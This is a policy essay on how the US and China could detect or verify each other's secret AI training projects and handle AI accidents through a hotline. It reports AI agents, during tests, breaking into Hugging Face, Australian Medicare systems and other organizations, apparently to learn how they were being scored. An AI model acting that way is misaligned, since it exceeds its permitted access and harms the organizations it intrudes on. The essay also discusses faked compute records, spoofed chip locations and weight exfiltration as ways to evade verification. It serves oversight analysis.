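Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. Suppose it lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100's rated speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume that each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run then needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 145,000 chips

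If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead, the site needs about 220 megawatts (MW). A run one-fifth that size, at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Beijing's draft export rules, needs about 29,000 chips and 43 MW. A developer that took 200 days would need half as many chips and half as much power.

Newer chips do more work per watt than the H100, which dates from 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, Google's site in Nebraska had the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of computing equipment in September 2026. Epoch projects that it will have the computing power of 904,000 H100s and 395 MW of equipment in the third quarter of 2028. Epoch estimates that cooling and other overheads add another 20–50% to these power figures.

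| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent, with overheads | Larger run | Smaller run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, as assumed above | 1.5 kW | 220 MW | 43 MW |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 1.4–1.8 kW | 210–260 MW | 41–52 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.5–0.7 kW | 76–95 MW | 15–19 MW |

A Chinese project that relied on Huawei's chips would probably be larger, because they do less work per watt than Nvidia's.

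American hyperscale data centers average about 1,625 watts per square meter, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). At that density, a data center for the 220 MW run would cover 135,000 square meters, or about 19 soccer fields. AI buildings can be much denser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assumes that 10 MW fits into about 2,000 square meters, which would shrink the data center to about six fields.

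A 220 MW site uses a lot of power for a building, but too little to show up in national electricity statistics. Epoch AI (2025) put 30,000 MW at roughly 5% of average American electricity demand and 2.5% of China's, so 220 MW is about 0.04% of American demand and 0.02% of Chinese demand.

### What satellites can find

Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for satellites, signals interception and other ways of watching a country without its consent. Satellites are the most obvious way to look for a data center. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation in satellite images. Chinese substations are often housed in buildings, but the cables coming out are still visible. Infrared images can also help, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

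Epoch's public database covered 13 of the largest American sites when it began in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and has since grown to 99 sites. Most are in the United States, where permits and company announcements make sites easier to track, so the database probably gives Beijing more information about American sites than it gives Washington about Chinese ones. Its Chinese entries include an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, with 213,211 Nvidia H20 chips, according to Globaia, a website that reproduces Epoch's data. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the site's chips equal about 32,000 H100s, just enough for the smaller run.

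Such estimates are rough. According to TechSpot, Epoch infers a site's power from the size and number of its cooling fans, and warns that the result can be off by a factor of two, depending on fan speed.

Exhaust from gas turbines can reveal a data center. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used NASA's TEMPO satellite instrument to track pollution from the power plant that feeds Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, as the plant's output grew. Colossus 2 has roughly 770,000 chips and draws almost 1,000 MW. The method would reveal much less about a data center powered by the ordinary grid.

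Joshua Clymer's study, which Koopmanschap and Barten analyze, is the main published test of how small a site satellites can find. His image classifier found every data center in the sample above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that. The smaller run in the table would still need slightly more than 10 MW in 2028.

| Size in H100s | Power | What an outsider might notice |
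|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant far too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a shipping container |

The 10 MW limit comes from one small study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Spy agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government were actively hiding sites, outsiders could not rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

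A rival that used stolen utility records to find large data centers would also have to work out which ones trained AI. A 2023 study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and it probably missed some in China. Cryptocurrency mines could be mistaken for AI data centers in these records because they draw the same steady load day and night.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to think that big construction projects would be detected. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recalls that open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. But a photograph of a silo does not show whether there is a missile in it, and a photograph of an AI building does not show what is inside either.

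### Chips, money and people

Chip sales leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's count, in which manufacturers have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips and researchers can name the companies that own 15.7 million of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is still about seven times what the larger run needs.

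The records are weakest for smuggled chips. Journalists and prosecutors have alleged diversions of chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the compute China had bought legally or made itself. Some of those chips may never have reached China, but Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is higher. The allegedly diverted chips would be enough for two of the larger runs if one buyer had them all, but nobody has shown that one buyer does.

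Banks and tax officials may notice the spending. Omaha's capital cost is about $45,000 per H100-equivalent, so a site for the larger run would cost around $6.5 billion. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that illicitly building a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly $441 million, and suggests auditing organizations suspected of undisclosed purchases. Audits would work better against a company than against a government. China's chip fund openly raised $47 billion in 2024, so officials could presumably find $6.5 billion in secret.

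A secret project also needs specialists, who may stop publishing or disappear from their usual jobs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. DeepSeek publishes so much that it would be similarly revealing if it stopped. A halt in publishing would reveal less at an American lab, where researchers already keep many methods private for commercial reasons.

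Intercepted messages and human sources could reveal far more than a photograph, and a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. As an illustration, if each of 2,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling the other side in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. With 200 people it is 18%. Spreading a project over many small sites might therefore not hide it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* describes such a network as needing tens of thousands of separate installations, each visited by technicians who could become sources.

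*Espionage in Our AI Future*, a March 2026 article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood it with noise and false information, making human sources more valuable. The CIA has an interest in this conclusion because it recruits human sources, but the argument is reasonable, since someone who has worked on a model can explain what it is for.

### How likely is detection?

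Nobody has published a reliable probability that one government would discover the other's secret AI project. The closest estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2040* has Washington and Beijing agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence, assuming China started a year before such a deal and both sides acted competently.

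Applied to the 20.2 million chips above, that would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. In 100 days, 20,000 chips could not finish even the smaller run, while 280,000 is nearly twice what the larger run needs. The scenario assumes a world with many more chips, and the group's median estimate for the hidden project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

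That estimate refers to unambiguous evidence. American intelligence could strongly suspect a secret project long before it had proof, and a government that fears a breakthrough may act on suspicion.

### What the building doesn't reveal

Finding the right building would not tell American analysts whether the chips inside are training a new model, serving customers of an old one or running weather forecasts. The US official who said DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia could not have learned that from an overhead photograph. Outsiders have studied at least one large site in the region, Huawei's Horinger data center. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November report on it, but knowing where Huawei's site is does not help much in finding DeepSeek's chips.

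A model's abilities are harder to discover than its location. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China could not test Anthropic's Mythos because it was not available, and would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. Washington could end up in the same position. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible futures, including a "black-box" scenario in which a powerful Chinese model stays inside labs and ministries and outsiders hear only rumors.

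Progress in algorithms leaves almost no physical trace. A researcher who finds a way to train the same model with half the compute may need only a small experiment to confirm it, and the discovery does not change how the data center looks.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell when AI begins to speed up AI research. A lab's cooling towers look the same whether people or AI agents design most of its experiments. Analysts might notice that the lab was releasing better models faster, or using more of its chips internally while hiring fewer researchers. But each of these signs has ordinary explanations, and the first disappears if the lab stops releasing models. Yet this development would worry a rival most, since it is the leading candidate for a red line in proposals to deter superintelligence by sabotage.

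### Why better algorithms weaken detection by size

The calculation at the start assumes a fixed amount of training. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the 220 MW run would need 73 MW after one year, 24 MW after two and 8 MW after three, which is below the size at which the satellite test worked. If chips also improved as fast as Epoch projects for Omaha, the run would fall below that size in about two years.

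This matters more for an agreement that bans a particular dangerous capability than for a race to have the best model. The biggest projects would probably stay big, because a government trying to overtake the leader would still gain from more chips, and its rivals would have the better methods too. But a government that wanted only a model with today's hacking skills could build one with fewer and fewer chips as methods improve.

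Some proposed limits on AI training are too low to enforce by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training above a certain size. Two set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days to reach. The other two set it at 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take about 2,900 and 290 H100s over the same period. A lower ceiling bans more of the dangerous models but lets a violator train in a much smaller building.

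### What an agreement would add

If the two governments agreed on limits, they could ask each other for access that satellites can't provide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because developers need it. Each side would first declare its chips and their locations.

Inspectors could then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if the host allowed it. They would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, partly because one model can be developed across many buildings. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Three firms supply the fast memory, and one,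 ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

That approach has two weaknesses in China's case. Chips hidden before the agreement would not be on any list. China is also building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as data centers.

The New START treaty set a precedent for regular visits by allowing the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year at the other's nuclear bases. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020 and political disputes kept them from resuming, so even a working system can fail.

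Counting chips does not show how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records every job, inspectors check the records, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, the smaller run would take up 29% of the capacity for 100 days, which would be hard to account for with other jobs. But a country with 2 million H100s could fit the same run into 1.4% of its total capacity, so inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the country's chip-hours.

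Inspectors can look for false records by repeating a random sample of computing jobs. If 1.4% of a country's job records are false, and repeating a job always exposes a false record, then inspectors who repeat 200 randomly chosen jobs have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.986²⁰⁰) of catching at least one. Repeating the jobs is the hard part, because it requires computers that both governments trust to report results accurately and keep the data secret.

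*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, three using hardware and three relying on people, so that a cheat who got past one check might still be caught by another. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also argues for combining imperfect methods. Together, the three papers suggest the following state of readiness.

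| Measure | What it would check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Declared chips are where they should be | Possible now, with the host's consent |
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Nobody is hiding sites or work | Nearly ready, but of unknown effectiveness |
| National intelligence | The same | Already in use |
| Repeating samples of declared jobs | Job records are true | Needs computers both sides trust |
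| Devices that monitor network traffic or power | Chips do only the declared work | Needs design, manufacture and testing |
| Security features inside chips | A chip's location and activity | Needs stronger security and perhaps new chips |

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometers from the server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think this method needs better security first.

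Progress on monitoring hardware has been slower than its supporters hoped. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one kind of monitoring device in less than two years. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the design of suitable network monitors as an open problem. Power meters are simpler, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that their readings alone cannot rule out undeclared work.

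Whistleblowing requires no new technology, but whistleblowers need protection. Wasil and colleagues point to an American program that pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed wrongdoing at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But a Chinese or American engineer who reported a secret military project to foreigners would be more likely to go to prison than to be rewarded. Regular interviews with staff might help if the host government allowed them to be private.

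### What inspectors might learn

Each government could reasonably fear that the other's inspectors were spies. An inspector might see a lab's training methods, its customers' data or its military work. A detailed map of a data center's power and cooling would also help anyone planning sabotage.

Engineers can reduce some of these losses. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes adding defenses to existing data centers so that hidden channels in or out carry very little data. That is too little for a cheat to secretly link the chips to others for an ordinary training run, and it would also slow anyone trying to copy a model out. At 5,000 bits a second, copying out the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The limit would not protect the ideas behind the weights, because a ten-page description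 of a new training method, about 50,000 characters of plain text, would take 80 seconds to send at the same speed.

Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study which argues that all the new American AI data centers are exposed to Chinese spying. If that is right, American labs may have fewer secrets left to protect than they hope, and inspections might reveal less to China than US officials assume.

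A government may also want to hide weakness. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each country photograph the other from the air, calling it spying. At the time, Americans greatly overestimated the Soviet bomber force, and photographs would have corrected them. A Chinese declaration might reveal that China had fewer working chips than Washington feared, which Beijing might not want the officials who set American export controls to know. An American lab might have to reveal that its security was poor.

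Smuggled chips would make it particularly awkward for China to declare its hardware honestly. Chinese companies would have to either list chips they had obtained in breach of American law or omit them and violate the agreement from the start. The US could offer an amnesty for chips already in China, but the people in Washington who most want to verify Chinese AI are often the ones who most want to punish the smuggling.

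## Could an AI accident be mistaken for an attack, and would a hotline help?

An AI accident could easily be mistaken for an attack in its first days, because an AI agent that has escaped from a test and a government hacker can leave similar traces. A hotline would help only if the lab responsible had noticed the accident and the other government answered. American labs were slow to notice such accidents in 2026, and Beijing has often failed to answer American calls during crises.

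### What the agents did

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, often online. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article does not give the date OpenAI told the Australian government.

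OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, so it could not have warned anyone for a week after the attack ended.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites during the summer, and that OpenAI disclosed this in late September. The company may have told the agencies privately before then. Anthropic said on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

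Australia, a close American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote in November that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

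### What a rival could tell in the first hours

Suppose an American lab's agents enter a Chinese power company's network overnight. By morning, Chinese investigators might have traced the traffic to an American cloud provider. That would show which computers the intruder used last, but not who was responsible, because hackers routinely rent or hijack computers in other countries. Signs that the intruder was using Claude or GPT would not show who was responsible either, since both have users around the world, probably including Chinese state hackers.

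Intent is harder to judge. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a state breaking into a network to watch for threats looks much like one preparing to attack it, because both begin by getting in and exploring. An AI agent can also break in for reasons that no investigator would guess. METR, a research organization that studied the Hugging Face attack, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was being scored. About 700 agents took part, so from outside the attack could have looked like a large, well-run campaign.

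The remaining question is whether a government was behind the intrusion. Washington would say a private company had made a mistake. Beijing might not believe it, because the Pentagon works with the leading labs and China's Commerce Ministry already accuses American security agencies of serving private companies. Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese lab, because it has already decided that Beijing "likely" knew about distillation.

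American officials have made this kind of mistake before. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers, and some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq. The FBI took most of the month to find that the hackers were two teenagers in California, with help from a young Israeli.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

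The two governments held their first AI talks of Trump's second term in September 2026. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described them in advance as the first official talks solely about AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led them as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts that the two governments then published of what Trump and Xi had agreed at their Washington summit.

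| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", though the Chinese text does not use it. This may just be a courtesy to Trump, who likes the term. But if an official interpreted "SI" in its older, stricter sense, the American text would not cover any incident that has happened so far.

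Bessent explained the American plans in a speech in New York on November 10. The channel would let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cites the official text. He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list that work.

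The two militaries were holding separate talks, and on November 2 and 3 officials met in Washington as the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the group's first meeting, although the two militaries had held a crisis communications working group by video in October 2020. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Both sides were also trying to finish a memorandum on crisis communication, but in early December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported slow progress and differing views within the US administration.

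Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". This was a notable change for a president who had resisted regulation, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

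Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares this with the account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their published accounts.

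The promise to keep humans in charge of military AI matters for accidents because a hotline is useless if machines retaliate before anyone can call. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which military actions the promise covers or how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its adversaries.

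The next AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to a single report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December.

### What counts as an incident, and who has to report it?

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. If every attempted intrusion counts, hotline staff will receive so many alerts that they may miss an important one. If only serious damage counts, the Medicare intrusion would not qualify, and neither would a similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry, even though the ministry might well think it was under attack.

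The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. That test depends on what the other side might fear, so it covers incidents that turn out to be harmless. A similar agreement for AI might require notice whenever a lab's AI agents enter the other country's government, military or power networks, whether or not they do any damage.

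Bessent's phrase about each country's own models is also hard to apply to Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run. If a criminal in Brazil uses it to attack an American hospital, Washington may call it a Chinese model, but Moonshot would have no record of the attack and Beijing would have nothing to report. A rule based on who was running the model would work better. It would also make Washington responsible for reporting an accident involving an American start-up's agent built on Qwen.

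Even a clear rule would depend on the labs. Washington can't report an accident that OpenAI hasn't discovered or disclosed, and the new Super Intelligence Force is still considering whether American labs should have to report accidents to their own government. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim knew before the responsible side did. A hotline used only by the responsible side to volunteer information would have carried no message that week, so the victim also needs to be able to use it to ask questions.

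If governments overestimate how quickly labs detect accidents, the absence of a hotline call could make an accident look like an attack. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 20% chance that an intrusion is an attack and assumes that a real attacker would never call. If it believes that Washington reports 90% of accidents within a day, a day without a call raises its estimate to 71%. If it knows that labs discover only 10% of accidents that quickly, its estimate rises only to 22%. It would therefore help if the two governments told each other how often they expect to miss an accident.

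### Who answers, and what do they reveal?

Neither government has said who will staff the channel. Bessent and He are senior enough to speak for their presidents, but a finance minister is an odd choice to take an urgent call about network logs. The delegations were mismatched at the first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says that Washington sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing seemed to regard the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialized matter of technology and security.

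A trade dispute could also end the AI dialogue, because the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, and the present trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. In August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks as well as military ones because it was angry about Taiwan.

The governments would also have to decide what to disclose. To explain the Medicare intrusion fully, OpenAI might have had to describe a model it was still training and what that model could do. A Chinese ministry that asked about a break-in would show Washington which intrusions it could detect. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that don't give away sensitive details. A first message could list the network addresses the agents had used, when they were active and how to block them. The receiving side could check all of that against its own records, and none of it would reveal how the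 model worked.

### The record of earlier hotlines

In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said the CIA had identified the wrong building. The two countries had opened a presidential hotline the year before, but when President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologize, Jiang did not speak to him for a week. China never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. This is a discouraging precedent for AI because the accident was real and the leader responsible wanted to explain it at once.

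Later attempts went little better. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials didn't answer the American embassy's calls for hours. The two militaries set up their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that when Americans tried a hotline to Beijing, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

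According to UA.News, Beijing also suspended a hotline in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Formally, Beijing canceled a set of military meetings, though American officials also complained of unanswered calls. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to resume military contacts but made little use of the restored channel.

Some calls did get through. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that in October 2020 American intelligence suggested China feared an imminent American attack. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. Milley later confirmed to the Senate that he made both calls to reassure Beijing.

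Beijing seems most likely to go silent when an incident is already public and its leaders have not yet agreed on a response, because a Chinese officer who answers too early may say something the Party later contradicts. If so, an AI channel has somewhat better prospects than the record suggests, since a government could report most intrusions before the press heard of them. A written alert would also help, because the officer on duty could receive it without replying. China can give notice when it wants to, as it did before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

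Chinese officials object that a hotline works like a seat belt for a reckless driver. American ships and aircraft may come closer to China if their commanders expect a phone call to prevent disaster. An American lab might likewise take less care with its AI agents if it expected Washington to resolve any incident with Beijing.

### Could a government use the channel to lie?

A state that had planned an intrusion could use the hotline to report it as an accident, which might delay retaliation while its hackers finished their work. A state could also stage a harmless intrusion to find out how quickly the other side noticed, who called and what they already knew. An apology doesn't help the receiver distinguish an accident from an attack if an attacker would send it as readily as an innocent lab.

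Moscow used a private channel to mislead Washington in 1962. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who carried messages between the Kremlin and Robert Kennedy, assured Kennedy that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive, when nuclear missiles were already on the island. Bolshakov may not have known that the assurance was false.

The best reply is that a government can be held to what it says, even when it lies. Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states have a reason to be honest with rivals because a government caught bluffing will have a harder time being believed in the next dispute. When American photographs revealed the missiles in Cuba, Moscow's false assurances made it look worse and helped Kennedy win support from Latin American governments. A denial also gives investigators a specific claim to test. If Beijing says that an intrusion came from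 a lab's faulty experiment and has stopped, the Americans can watch for the same tools elsewhere.

This works only if the truth is likely to come out. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Moscow blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story until 1992, with few consequences. American labs leak more than Chinese ones, and their employees testify to Congress, so an American lie about an AI accident would probably be exposed sooner than a Chinese one. Requiring addresses and times with every alert would make lying harder for both governments, because a false explanation would have to match records the other side already held.
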